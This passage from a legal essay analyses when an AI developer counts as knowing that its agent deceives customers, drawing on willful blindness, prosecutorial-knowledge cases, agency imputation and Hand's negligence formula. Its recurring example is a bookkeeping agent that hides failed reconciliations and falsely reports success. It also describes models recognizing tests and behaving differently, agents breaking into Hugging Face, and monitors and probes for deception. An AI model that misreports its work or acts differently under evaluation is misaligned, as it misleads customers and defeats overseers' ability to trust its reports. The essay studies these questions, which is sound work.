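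The justices unanimously disagreed. What matters is what the defendant itself believed when it submitted the claim, and not what somebody else might have believed or what its lawyers thought of later. The opinion, which prosecutors attached to the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) in a separate case against the insurer Cigna, illustrates this with a road sign that allows only "reasonable speeds". A driver who has heard from a police officer that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable can hardly argue, after driving at 80, that another driver might have read the sign differently. (The justices did not decide whether the pharmacies had in fact known that their claims were false.)

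The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose early test results were open to interpretation. Expert testimony that a reasonable engineer could have dismissed the results as noise will not help much if the developer's own engineers wrote at the time that they were probably real. But the focus on actual belief can also protect a developer whose engineers honestly thought the results were noise, even if most other engineers would have disagreed.

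*SuperValu* also describes deliberate ignorance more broadly than *Global-Tech* does. Under the False Claims Act, a defendant is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a "substantial risk" that its statement is false, even if not a high probability, and avoids checking. In a footnote, the justices left open whether a defendant who was not conscious of a risk could still be reckless under the Act because the risk was so obvious that it should have known of it. If so, "knowingly" in the Act would cover something close to constructive knowledge.

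### Is blindness as bad as knowledge?

Courts usually assert, without explaining why, that willful blindness is as culpable as knowledge. Alexander Sarch tries to explain it in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He imagines the chief executive of a company called CarCo, who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, the executive tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the subject to him again, and not to discuss it with any engineer who might know. The managers are in fact faking the tests.

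Sarch starts from the view that people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for interests the law protects. The CarCo executive is at least reckless, because he lets the company go on selling cars despite a serious suspicion. He has also deliberately refused an easy chance to find out whether he is harming anyone, which shows further disregard. The recklessness and the refusal together can make him as culpable as an executive who knew. If the law excused him, other executives could profit from crimes as long as they took care not to learn the details. Sarch quotes Judge Jed Rakoff, who wondered whether top bankers before the 2008 financial crisis had failed to ask about growing evidence of mortgage fraud because they did not want to hear the answer.

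Sarch defends punishing willfully ignorant people as if they knew the facts, although he accepts that they did not and calls the doctrine a legal fiction. He also wants to restrict the doctrine, because some willfully ignorant people are less culpable than people who know.

*Knowledge by any other name* (John Child, 2021) agrees that such people can deserve blame but objects to calling their state of mind knowledge. Child thinks courts should never treat one mental state as another just because the two are equally culpable. A judge who thinks a vandal is as bad as a thief still cannot convict the vandal of theft. The distinction matters because legislatures choose different mental states for different offenses, and Kennedy thought that judges who substitute one for another are doing the legislature's job.

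Child also worries about how far the fiction would extend. He asks whether the law should treat somebody who sets fire to a building without knowing whether it is occupied as knowing that people were inside, because she could have checked every room. Similarly, a developer that is aware of some risk can always run another thousand tests. Child reports Sarch's answer that the duty to investigate no longer applies when investigating would be too burdensome or harmful. That helps with the bookkeeping agent, where building 150,000 realistic tests by hand is a heavy burden but writing a short program is not.

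Child's objection is strong against judges who read willful blindness into a statute that mentions only knowledge. It is much weaker when the legislature has written deliberate ignorance into the statute, as Congress did in the False Claims Act. Courts applying such a statute can convict defendants or find them liable without pretending that they knew.

Kennedy also cautioned in *Global-Tech* that culpability may depend on a person's reasons for staying ignorant. A defense lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying may be less culpable than one who knowingly presents perjury. Developers can have respectable reasons too. A developer that does not read its business customers' sessions because it promised them confidentiality is in a different position from one that avoids them for fear of what they might contain.

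### How strong must the suspicion be?

The sources differ on how sure a defendant has to be. Suppose a developer's managers think there is a 35% chance that the bookkeeping agent regularly hides failed reconciliations, and they cancel the check that would show whether it does. Neither the *Model Penal Code* nor *Global-Tech* would count this as knowledge, because 35% is not a high probability. Sarch would probably count it as willful ignorance. He requires only a sufficiently serious suspicion, gives 30% to 40% as an example, and lets the threshold vary with the harm at stake. Under the False Claims Act, 35% could well be a substantial risk.

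Sarch thinks the Code is too broad in another respect. A courier who believes there is a 60% chance of drugs in a suitcase, but cannot feasibly check and makes no effort to stay ignorant, might count as knowing under the Code. Sarch calls this mere recklessness. *Global-Tech* matches his view to the extent that it requires deliberate avoidance.

### Four developers

Many AI developers will neither have done their due diligence nor been "willfully blind", the two possibilities Rane asks about. The four developers below each sell an agent that, like the bookkeeping agent, regularly reports failed reconciliations as successful, and the question in each case is whether the developer counts as knowing this. The *Global-Tech* elements apply unless stated otherwise.

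**A developer stops a probe study after early positive results.** At the error rates assumed earlier, about 1 in 830 of the probe's flags is real. Reviewers read 2,500 flagged sessions and find three in which the agent hid a failed match. The lead researcher writes in a memo that this is very probably a pattern and proposes comparing every success message with the records. The head of the product reads the memo, believes it, cancels the study and tells the team not to raise the matter again. This is willful blindness, though a prosecutor might not need that doctrine, because a jury could infer from these facts that the head of the product actually knew.

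The result changes if the team stopped when it had many flags that nobody had read. Nearly all would be false alarms, so they would give the team little reason to believe that its agent was deceiving anyone. Stopping then could be careless, or sensible if the team had found a better method. The most useful evidence would be dated records showing what the researchers believed, who had read their memo before the cancellation, and whether the team kept the flagged sessions for later.

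Motive could matter as well. According to Sarch, some federal appeals courts require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later, although the Ninth Circuit has rejected this requirement. Under that requirement, a manager who canceled the study only to meet a launch date would not be willfully blind. Sarch also rejects it, and his example of the CarCo executive shows why the requirement may be too lenient. A company that chooses a new headquarters over finding out about fraud shows little more regard for the people it may be harming than a company that stays ignorant to have a defense.

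A developer that never builds a probe is, on that fact alone, at most careless. It may have read that other companies' agents report unfinished work as done. That is a reason to check its own agent, but it doesn't show that the developer believed its agent was probably doing the same. A probe may also have offered little, since the developer had no examples of the fault to train it on. If the developer compares the agent's messages with its records instead, it has not avoided the facts.

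Doing nothing can sometimes count as willful blindness, even though *Global-Tech* requires "deliberate actions". Jewell's avoidance consisted largely of not looking into a compartment, and Sarch's definition expressly covers a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps. Suppose 40 customers had complained that a model falsely reported success, the chief executive believed the customers, and an engineer offered to build a probe. If the chief executive refused in writing because the company would have to disclose the results, a court could reasonably find willful blindness. Forgetting to answer the engineer would not be enough, because Sarch treats a person who meant to investigate but forgot or got distracted as negligent.

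**A developer relies only on tests that it knows the model recognizes.** This is the hardest of the four cases. The developer is like Pentalpha, which paid for a patent search but withheld the fact most likely to make it succeed. A developer that chooses a test because it expects to find nothing has deliberately avoided the truth, especially if it could have used realistic tests built from real conversations, as OpenAI did.

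It is difficult to show that the developer suspected deception. A developer can know that a test is uninformative without believing that the model is deceptive, because a model can recognize a test and still behave just as honestly with customers. On these facts alone, the developer is probably reckless rather than willfully blind if it understands that there is a serious risk of deception that its tests would miss. It would be only careless if it knew that the model recognized the tests but never considered that this might affect the results.

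Evidence that the model behaved worse whenever it did not recognize a test would bring the developer much closer to willful blindness, as would a message rejecting a more realistic test because of what it might reveal. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that courts that accept the equal-culpability rationale should also let some reckless ignorance substitute for knowledge. On that view, this developer could count as knowing even without a high degree of suspicion, if its recklessness was bad enough.

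The developer's statements to buyers may matter more than the labels given to the legal tests. Suppose the developer sells the agent to a federal agency and, as a condition of payment, certifies that it has tested the agent adequately for false reports. If it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the certification is untrue, it has the state of mind that the False Claims Act requires, and the agency's lawyers would not have to prove willful blindness.

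**A developer tells an outside evaluator not to report a category of finding.** Deliberate avoidance is easiest to prove here because the developer has given an order that keeps information from it, as the CarCo executive did. The order can also be evidence of suspicion, because a developer that excludes "false reports of completed work" from an otherwise broad evaluation may well expect the evaluator to find some. If it had also received internal warnings about such reports and its managers believed them, it was willfully blind.

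But the exclusion may have an innocent explanation. A second evaluator may already cover that category, or the first one's method for it may be unreliable. The instruction may also restrict only what the evaluator publishes, in which case the developer still receives the findings and has actual knowledge once it reads them. Drafts of the contract and messages about why someone removed the category would probably decide the case. If the developer cannot give any reason for the exclusion, a jury could infer a bad one, as the justices did from Sham's silence to his lawyer.

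One employee may suspect the fault while another stops the inquiry. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant, courts can sometimes impute the missing knowledge to the company. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2020), in a review of *Criminally Ignorant*, calls this extension "particularly illuminating". Whether a court may pool what several employees know or suspect is a separate question.

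### Suspicions that nobody can check

Willful blindness requires a suspicion of a particular fact. Almost any developer would agree that its model very probably deceives someone in some way over 10 million sessions. If that were enough, every large developer would always meet the first element, and general knowledge would count as knowledge of each specific fault. As with foreseeability, the suspicion has to be definite enough that an engineer would know what to look for.

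Avoidance also requires an available method that could have revealed the fact. If a false statement occurs once in 10 million sessions, contradicts no record and leaves the customer satisfied, the developer has no complaint to ignore and no promising study to cancel. A developer that declines to spend a fortune on a method that would probably fail is not avoiding the facts in any useful sense either.

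The *Model Penal Code* is an exception because it does not require avoidance. Suppose the May version of an agent had a fault that the developer understood well, and the developer trained the November version the same way. The new version recognizes every test, and the developer cannot see customers' sessions, so it has no way to confirm whether the fault remains. If the developer's engineers think the fault is very probably still there, the Code could treat them as knowing about it. Under *Global-Tech*, they would only be reckless if they released the agent anyway.

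A sincere belief that the agent is honest defeats a claim of willful blindness, even if the belief is foolish. Suppose the bookkeeping developer's managers really thought that 3,000 clean tests ruled out a fault that occurs once in 50,000 sessions. They would be wrong, and a civil court could hold that a careful company would have known better. But they would not have blinded themselves to the fault, because they did not suspect it. Jurors do not have to believe that the managers thought this, and they will be less inclined to if the company's statisticians explained the error to the managers before release.

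A developer can move from sincere ignorance to willful blindness without changing its product. Probes for hidden goals improved so much during 2026 that a developer that could not check its model for a suspected hidden goal in May might have been able to by November. If it still thought a hidden goal very likely and refused to try such a probe for fear of what it would show, its ignorance would no longer be an excuse.

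## Whose knowledge counts as the developer's?

An engineer at a large developer may see a fault that the people selling the model never hear about. Willful blindness does not cover this case well, because it requires somebody who suspected the fault and avoided confirming it. A court must therefore decide whose knowledge counts before it can say that the company knew. Criminal courts have dealt with a similar question for decades, in cases where a prosecution witness lies and an official other than the trial prosecutor knows it.

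### The prosecutor and the lying witness

In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not knowingly use false evidence to obtain a conviction, or leave it uncorrected, even if the lie concerns only the witness's credibility. The case began in 1938, when four men set out to rob a Chicago cocktail lounge and an off-duty policeman died in the shooting. One of the robbers, George Hamer, was already serving 199 years for the murder when he became the main witness against another, Henry Napue. Hamer testified that nobody had promised him anything. The prosecutor had promised to recommend a shorter sentence, but he let the denial stand and then had Hamer repeat it. He had actual knowledge that the testimony was false because he had made the promise himself.

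In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the prosecutor who tried the case may not have known about a colleague's promise to a witness. Robert Taliento, a bank teller, was the only witness linking John Giglio to some forged money orders. One federal prosecutor promised not to charge Taliento if he testified. Another tried the case and told the jury that Taliento had received no such promise. He later swore that his colleague had assured him there was none. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial without deciding which prosecutor was right. It treated the prosecutor's office as a single entity, so one lawyer's promise counted as the government's. For this use of imputed knowledge, it cited a rule from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The justices thought a large office could set up procedures to pass relevant information to every lawyer on a case.

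Constructive knowledge appears in *United States v. Agurs* (1976), where the U.S. Supreme Court described the false-testimony cases as those in which the prosecution "knew, or should have known" of the perjury. *Agurs* itself concerned undisclosed evidence, not perjury. A woman who had stabbed a man to death claimed self-defense, and the prosecutor had not told her lawyer about the man's earlier weapons convictions. The justices upheld her conviction, partly because the jury already knew he had been carrying two knives. But they added that if a prosecutor's file contains strong evidence of innocence, the law should presume that he recognizes its significance "even if he has actually overlooked it".

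In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must learn of any favorable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. An informant known as Beanie had led detectives to Curtis Kyles, who was tried for the 1984 shooting of Dolores Dye outside a New Orleans grocery store. The prosecution's best eyewitness had told the police that the killer was about 5 feet 4 or 5, with a medium build. This fitted Beanie, who admitted driving Dye's car, much better than Kyles, who was about six feet tall and thin. The defense did not get the statement before the trial. Louisiana argued that some of the withheld evidence had not reached the prosecutor until after the trial. The Court ordered a new trial by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that excusing prosecutors for what the police had not told them would let the police decide what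 a fair trial required.

The most recent case shows that little evidence can be enough to prove actual knowledge. Justin Sneed beat a motel owner to death and testified that the manager, Richard Glossip, had offered him money to do it. Sneed's testimony was the only direct evidence against Glossip. At a 2004 retrial, Sneed said that he had asked for cold medicine in jail and somehow received lithium, and that he had "never seen no psychiatrist or anything". In fact, a jail psychiatrist, Dr. Trombka, had prescribed the lithium for bipolar disorder. Nearly two decades later, Oklahoma disclosed the prosecutor's notes from an interview with Sneed before the retrial, which include the words "on Lithium?" and "Dr Trumpet?".

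In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), a majority of the Supreme Court concluded that the prosecutor knew Sneed's testimony was false, as the state's own attorney general had conceded. The majority relied on the prosecutor's notes and on the prosecution's almost certain access to Sneed's medical file. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority about what *Napue* requires, but thought the notes had other possible explanations. She suggested that the prosecutor may have found the references confusing and never looked into them. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Fourteenth Amendment — Capital Punishment — Prosecutorial Discretion — Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), also calls the notes only "arguably" suggestive. If Barrett's explanation is right, the majority found actual knowledge where there was only constructive knowledge, meaning what the prosecutor would have learned by following up the question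 marks in her notes. AI developers should expect the same problem, because their engineers often raise questions in written messages.

The Oklahoma court in *Glossip* had thought that Sneed was probably in denial about his illness and so had not clearly testified falsely. The Supreme Court replied that Sneed's beliefs were irrelevant, because what mattered was that the testimony was false and that the prosecutor knew it. A court that took this approach to the bookkeeping agent could ask what the developer knew without first deciding what, if anything, the agent believed.

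### Where the prosecutor's duty stops

The duty in *Kyles* covers the prosecution team, meaning people who act for the government in the particular case, such as a detective working on it. The team usually doesn't include an official at an unrelated agency who has a useful document, though lawyers often argue about the boundary.

The evidence must also be material. Prosecutors do not have to give the defense their whole file, and a defendant gets a new trial over withheld favorable evidence only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing all of it would have changed the result. The standard is easier for defendants to meet when the prosecution knew that testimony was false. Under *Glossip*, the state must then in effect prove beyond a reasonable doubt that its error did not contribute to the verdict.

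These cases do not create a general duty to discover what nobody on the team knows. Poulin's *Convictions Based on Lies* describes the case of Souter, a Michigan man convicted of murder after prosecution witnesses testified that his bottle had an edge sharp enough to cause the fatal wound. The edge was dull, and a car had probably hit the victim. The state courts still refused him a new trial, although a federal appeals court later let him bring his claim after the normal deadline. In practice, "should have known" protects defendants less than it seems to. Poulin complains that many courts demand more proof of knowledge than the Supreme Court's decisions require, and she argues that important false testimony should undo a conviction even if nobody in the government knew it was false.

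The Supreme Court has occasionally gone further. In *Mesarosh v. United States*, a 1956 case that Poulin discusses, the government reported that one of its key witnesses had given false testimony in other proceedings. The Court granted a new trial even though the prosecution had not known this when it called him to testify.

### A new trial is not a punishment

Courts can attribute knowledge to prosecutors broadly because doing so implies little blame. In *Agurs*, the Supreme Court explained that a failure to disclose violates the Constitution because of "the character of the evidence, not the character of the prosecutor". The defendant gets a fair trial, and the prosecutor usually pays no damages. In *Imbler v. Pachtman*, decided the same year, the Court held that a convicted man could not sue a prosecutor for damages even for knowingly using false testimony at his trial.

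A developer found to have known about a deception could face punitive damages or, under some statutes, a conviction. It also does not have a prosecutor's special duty to see that justice is done. The reasoning in *Kyles* therefore cannot show that a developer is blameworthy whenever someone on its staff knew something.

The analogy works better when a customer only wants the harm repaired. Suppose a business asks the bookkeeping developer to refund its fees and correct its books. Like a new trial, this repairs the harm without punishing anybody, and it would be odd to refuse because the engineer who knew about the fault worked in a different department. If the customer asks for punitive damages, it matters a great deal who knew and what they did about it.

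### From one employee to the company

Ordinary agency law would cover that engineer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a company is generally deemed to know what an employee knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the employee's duties. If the engineer responsible for the reconciliation tool sees the agent hide a failed match, the developer is deemed to know about it even if he tells nobody. If a cook in the company cafeteria overhears him talking about it, her knowledge does not count as the developer's, because the fact is not material to her duties.

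The same rule applies to the early warnings OpenAI had before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the team that saw the signs in late May was responsible for watching for them, OpenAI as a company knew about them then. The rule does not establish that the leaders who later ran the response knew, because it imputes an employee's knowledge to the company, not to colleagues. This could affect the size of a damages award. California, for example, generally allows punitive damages against a company for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault in some way, such as by authorizing it.

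A company's knowledge is harder to determine when no single employee knows all the relevant facts. The best-known decision is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions above that amount, but the bank did not file the reports on time. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing knowledge among its staff.

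Courts and scholars disagree about how far that reasoning goes. The crime required willfulness as well as knowledge, and the jury could find willfulness if the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report, so some critics think the case was really about avoidance. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to let jurors establish a company's state of mind under the False Claims Act by adding up pieces of innocent knowledge, because that would amount to a loose form of constructive knowledge, which the Act does not cover.

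Suppose an engineer knows that matches failed in 40,200 of the bookkeeping agent's sessions last month, and an analyst in another department knows that the agent reported 40,000 failures to customers. Neither has seen the other's figure. The difference is the 200 sessions in which the agent hid a failure. If a court pools what they know, the company has both numbers. But nobody has compared them, and even someone who did might first blame the gap on dropped connections or a counting error.

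The D.C. Circuit has the better view of cases like this. The company knows two figures but does not know of a deception, and treating it as though it had subtracted one from the other imputes constructive knowledge under another name. This makes little difference to an ordinary negligence claim, because the customer can argue that a careful company would have compared the figures. It matters under a statute that punishes only knowing conduct, because a company could be convicted on its employees' pooled knowledge even though none of them knew anything was wrong.

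### Alerts, logs and outside testers

Suppose an automated monitor emails the engineer on duty that a session looks deceptive, and the engineer never opens the message. He does not actually know about the warning, but a court could easily find that he had reason to know, because reading alerts was his job, and impute that to the company. Similarly, under *Agurs*, a prosecutor is presumed to recognize the significance of evidence in his own file even if he overlooked it.

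What the company is then deemed to know depends on what the engineer would have learned from the message. At the error rates assumed earlier, only 1 in 830 of a probe's flags is real, so he would have learned almost nothing from reading one. An alert from a program that compares success messages with actual matches would usually be right. If that alert sat unread for a month, the developer would find it hard to claim ignorance.

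The developer's stored logs record both the failed matches and the false reports, but nobody has read those entries, so no employee has knowledge of them that a court could impute to the company. *Kyles* does not help either, because it concerns what other people on the team know, not what is in their files. The majority in *Glossip* did rely on access to a medical file, but it also had notes showing that the prosecutor had discussed lithium with the witness.

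The presumption from *Agurs* also fits logs on this scale poorly. A lawyer can read a case file in a few days. At five minutes a session, reading the agent's 10 million sessions from one month would occupy about 5,000 people for a month. A short program could search the same logs for mismatches, so the developer may still have constructive knowledge of what they contain. That depends on whether reasonable care required the search and whether the developer's contracts with customers allow it.

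Once a contractor delivers a red-team report to the person who is supposed to receive it, the developer should be charged with knowing what it plainly describes, even if that person files it unread. A finding that never reaches the report is a harder case. Suppose a tester at the contractor saw the AI agent hide a failed match but left it out for lack of space. The rule cited in *Giglio*, from the American Law Institute's older *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, covers matters that an agent has a duty to report to the person it works for. It seems to cover a tester whose whole job is to report faults, if the contractor counts as the developer's agent and not merely as a supplier.

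The detectives in *Kyles* were investigating the same case as the prosecutor, though they did not work for the prosecutor either. By analogy, the developer should be responsible for what the contractor learned while testing this AI agent, but not for what the same contractor learned under a confidentiality agreement with a rival. The modern *Restatement* makes an exception for facts that an agent owes someone else a duty not to disclose.

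### Assessors with employee-like access

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

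More permanent arrangements followed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

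The law should not impute an assessor's private knowledge to the developer, even if the assessor has the same logins as an engineer and sees the same false reports. It makes sense to impute employees' knowledge to a company because they work on its behalf, under its control, and have a duty to tell it what it needs to know. An assessor has to be free of that control for anyone to trust the assessment. Similarly, we would not say that a bank knew what an examiner suspected but had not yet told it.

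This changes once the assessor tells someone responsible for receiving its findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. This arrangement would also give a court a date on which the company learned of a fault. They want assessors to publish at least quarterly, so without such a channel a finding could take up to three months to reach the developer. Even an assessor's question can put a company on notice. If someone from METR asked the bookkeeping developer for every session in which a match failed and the agent reported success, the engineer who ran the search would probably look at the results.

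Developers also have a practical reason to care whose knowledge counts as theirs. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may worry about assessors uncovering improprieties that create legal risks. They propose agreeing in advance on how to handle publication, redaction and court-ordered disclosure. The agreement could also name the people an assessor must notify before the developer is treated as having notice. A court could reject such a clause if the developer used it to keep bad news from its own staff. The assessors' agreed scope also matters. The three areas that Charnock and colleagues prioritize mainly concern how developers manage risks from their own internal use of AI, so an assessor working on those might never see a customer's books.

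### Does the model's own knowledge count?

In the bookkeeping example, the agent always has the record of the failed match. If that record counted as the developer's knowledge, nobody would need to search the logs or trace an unread email.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that developers and users can avoid responsibility by pointing to a system's independence. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it sends out other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can point to the system's many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang would not make AI systems legal persons, but would have courts examine how the system works as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its safety design for the standard of care, and its "predictive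 processing" for foresight.

One could take the last of these to mean that a system's own predictions measure its developer's constructive knowledge. On this reading, if the bookkeeping agent could predict that a false report would mislead a customer, its developer should have foreseen it too. This reading is appealing where the prediction is easy to obtain. When asked, for example, Mythos 5 often answered that an attack like its own would be harmful. Any developer can ask its model such questions, and a careful one might be expected to do so.

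But predicting that an act would cause harm is different from predicting that the model will commit it, and Mythos 5's answers did not show that it would attack. A developer also cannot use a prediction it cannot read. If the warning exists only in the agent's internal activity, the developer would need a probe that works on this kind of deception, and the question is then whether reasonable care required one. Oddly, the measure would also deem a developer with a more capable model to foresee more than a competitor with a weaker one, even if their engineers had the same tools and ran the same tests.

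Agency law offers a more direct route because it already imputes an agent's knowledge to its principal, the party the agent works for. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyze AI agents, including the problems that arise when an agent is disloyal or has information its principal lacks. He also warns that the usual remedies, such as monitoring, may work badly for agents that make uninterpretable decisions and act at great speed and scale. The law does not currently treat software as an agent in the legal sense, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the following argument is only an analogy.

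If the analogy held, the developer would be deemed to know about each of the 200 false reports as soon as the agent made it. But agency law has an adverse-interest exception. The law normally imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal partly because agents are supposed to tell their principals what matters, and an agent who is cheating the principal will not. Under the *Restatement*, the agent's knowledge is therefore not imputed if the agent acts adversely to the principal and intends to serve only its own purposes or someone else's. A model that misleads its own developer looks rather like a disloyal agent.

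But the exception is narrow. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), which arose from a fraud at the brokerage Refco, New York's highest court held that an agent must have totally abandoned the principal's interests for the exception to apply. A fraud that helps the company, even briefly, does not qualify. The bookkeeping agent's false reports keep customers satisfied and paying, so a developer relying on the exception would have to explain why it had profited from the disloyalty. It would have a better case if the agent also hid its failures from the developer's tests. Even then, it is unclear what it would mean for a model to act solely for its own purposes.

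The exception also has a limit that would help customers. Even if an agent was disloyal, the law imputes its knowledge to the principal where that is necessary to protect a third party who dealt with the principal in good faith, such as a small business that bought the bookkeeping service. But if the business bought the service from a deployer, it might not be able to use the limit against the developer, because it dealt with the deployer. A prosecutor seeking to punish the developer could not use the limit, since the state was not a customer.

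The analogy would roughly make developers responsible to honest customers for the information in their models, without exposing them to punishment for it. That result is tolerable, but the reasoning behind it is too broad. If a model's information counted as its developer's knowledge, every developer would by definition know about every deception by its model, however rare it was and however hard anyone had looked, so knowledge would no longer distinguish one developer from another.

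Courts avoided the same problem with ordinary witnesses. In *Napue*, the robber Hamer knew that he was lying about the promise, but the Supreme Court asked what the prosecutor knew. If Hamer's own knowledge had counted, every lie by a prosecution witness would have been a knowing use of false testimony. A detective who lies on the stand is harder to classify because he works for the state. *Napue* cited *Curran v. Delaware* (1958), in which an appeals court ruled against the state in such a case. A developer's model resembles the detective more than it resembles Hamer, since the developer made it and it does the developer's work. But a model cannot owe anyone a legal duty, whereas a detective can be held to a duty to tell the prosecutor the truth. If lawmakers want developers to pay for every deception, they can impose strict liability, which doesn't require treating the developer as if it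 knew.

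## How much checking does reasonable care require?

A customer who sues the bookkeeping agent's developer for negligence has to prove that a careful developer would have checked for the false reports and that the check would probably have found them. She does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about them. Whether a careful developer would have found the reports also largely determines whether the developer had constructive knowledge of them, meaning that the law treats it as having known. The best-known American method for deciding how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge.

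### Hand's formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a pier in New York harbor with a cargo of flour. It broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, then drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the afternoon before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

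Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty of care depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution when B is less than P × L. Hand put no figures into the formula, but the court thought it fair to expect somebody aboard during working hours because the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic and a barge could easily break loose. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so lawyers and economists now usually compare the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents.

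### The formula applied to the bookkeeping agent

Suppose the developer uses the detector from the earlier example, which catches 120 of the 200 false reports a month and also flags about 100,000 honest sessions. Reviewing the flagged sessions at $5 each costs about $500,000 a month. If each false report would cost a customer $5,000, and the developer corrects the ones it catches before the loss occurs, monitoring prevents $600,000 in losses a month and reasonable care requires it. If each would cost $2,000, monitoring prevents only $240,000 in losses, and reasonable care does not require it. The break-even point is a loss of a little under $4,200 per false report.

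A better detector lowers that figure. If it catches the same 120 but wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest sessions, the reviews cost about $50,000, and the monitor is worth having if each false report costs more than about $420. At 0.01%, the break-even loss is about $47. A better detector can therefore create a duty to monitor even when the agent and its customers haven't changed.

Rare but very large losses matter too, because L is an average. Suppose most false reports cost $2,000, but one in 1,000 hides a shortage that ruins a business and costs $4 million. The average loss rises to about $6,000, and catching 120 false reports now saves about $720,000. A developer that considered only its typical customer would wrongly conclude that it could skip the monitor.

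The developer also has cheaper options than reading every flag. A random sample of 2,500 flags costs $12,500 and has about a 95% chance of including a real case. Once the developer knows about the fault, it can try to fix the agent. A fix would protect all 200 customers a month instead of 120, which at $2,000 each is worth $400,000 a month. So reasonable care can require the sample even where it does not require the full review. The short program that compares success messages with actual matches is better still, because it might cost a few thousand dollars and would make the detector unnecessary for this fault.

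All these sums assume 200 false reports, a figure the developer does not have. A court should use the probability of the fault that a careful developer would have estimated beforehand. If that estimate is 10%, the expected saving from the full review falls from $600,000 to $60,000, far below its cost. The sample's expected saving falls to $38,000 in the first month, still three times its cost. Published studies of the same fault in other agents raise the estimate. General knowledge that agents deceive can therefore increase how much a developer has to check, even if it does not show that the developer knew its own agent did.

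Jurors seldom see the formula, and Hand himself doubted that anyone could use it precisely. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available. Developers are better placed than barge owners because they can get these statistics from a month of logs, at least for faults that leave a trace.

### When nobody else runs the check

The developer may argue that none of its competitors runs the check either. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. These two had no working radio receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. The Second Circuit still held the owners liable. Hand conceded that common practice is usually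 prudent, but wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave great protection.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974), a later medical case, involved a risk about as rare as the bookkeeping agent's. A woman of 32 had lost much of her sight to glaucoma that her eye doctors had not tested for. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, because the test was cheap and harmless and blindness is serious. Few courts have followed *Helling*, and critics objected that the judges had ignored the harm false alarms cause. The same objection applies to a detector that produces 830 flags for every real case, but not to a program that compares two records.

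Industry practice carries more weight as evidence against a developer that falls below it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. But there are few precise standards for AI. Choi points out that the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad principles, leaves the thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks.

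The standard can also rise with the defendant's skill. Choi would expect an AI modeler to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, and a person who cleans training data to know much less. He also describes the general standard as the same for a professional racing driver and a teenager with a new license. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lets a jury take above-average skill or knowledge into account. A jury can therefore consider the fact that a laboratory has built an unusually good probe, but a start-up's inexperience doesn't lower the standard it must meet.

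Doctors and lawyers have usually taken enough care if they followed an established custom, even one that most of their profession disagrees with. Choi thinks this rule may suit AI developers better than the ordinary one because their practices are still changing. Adopting it would largely undo *The T.J. Hooper* for AI. If no respected group of developers compared success messages with records, a developer could skip the comparison without being found negligent. Choi still expects courts to catch obviously unacceptable practices, and recommends that somebody compile a list of the worst ones.

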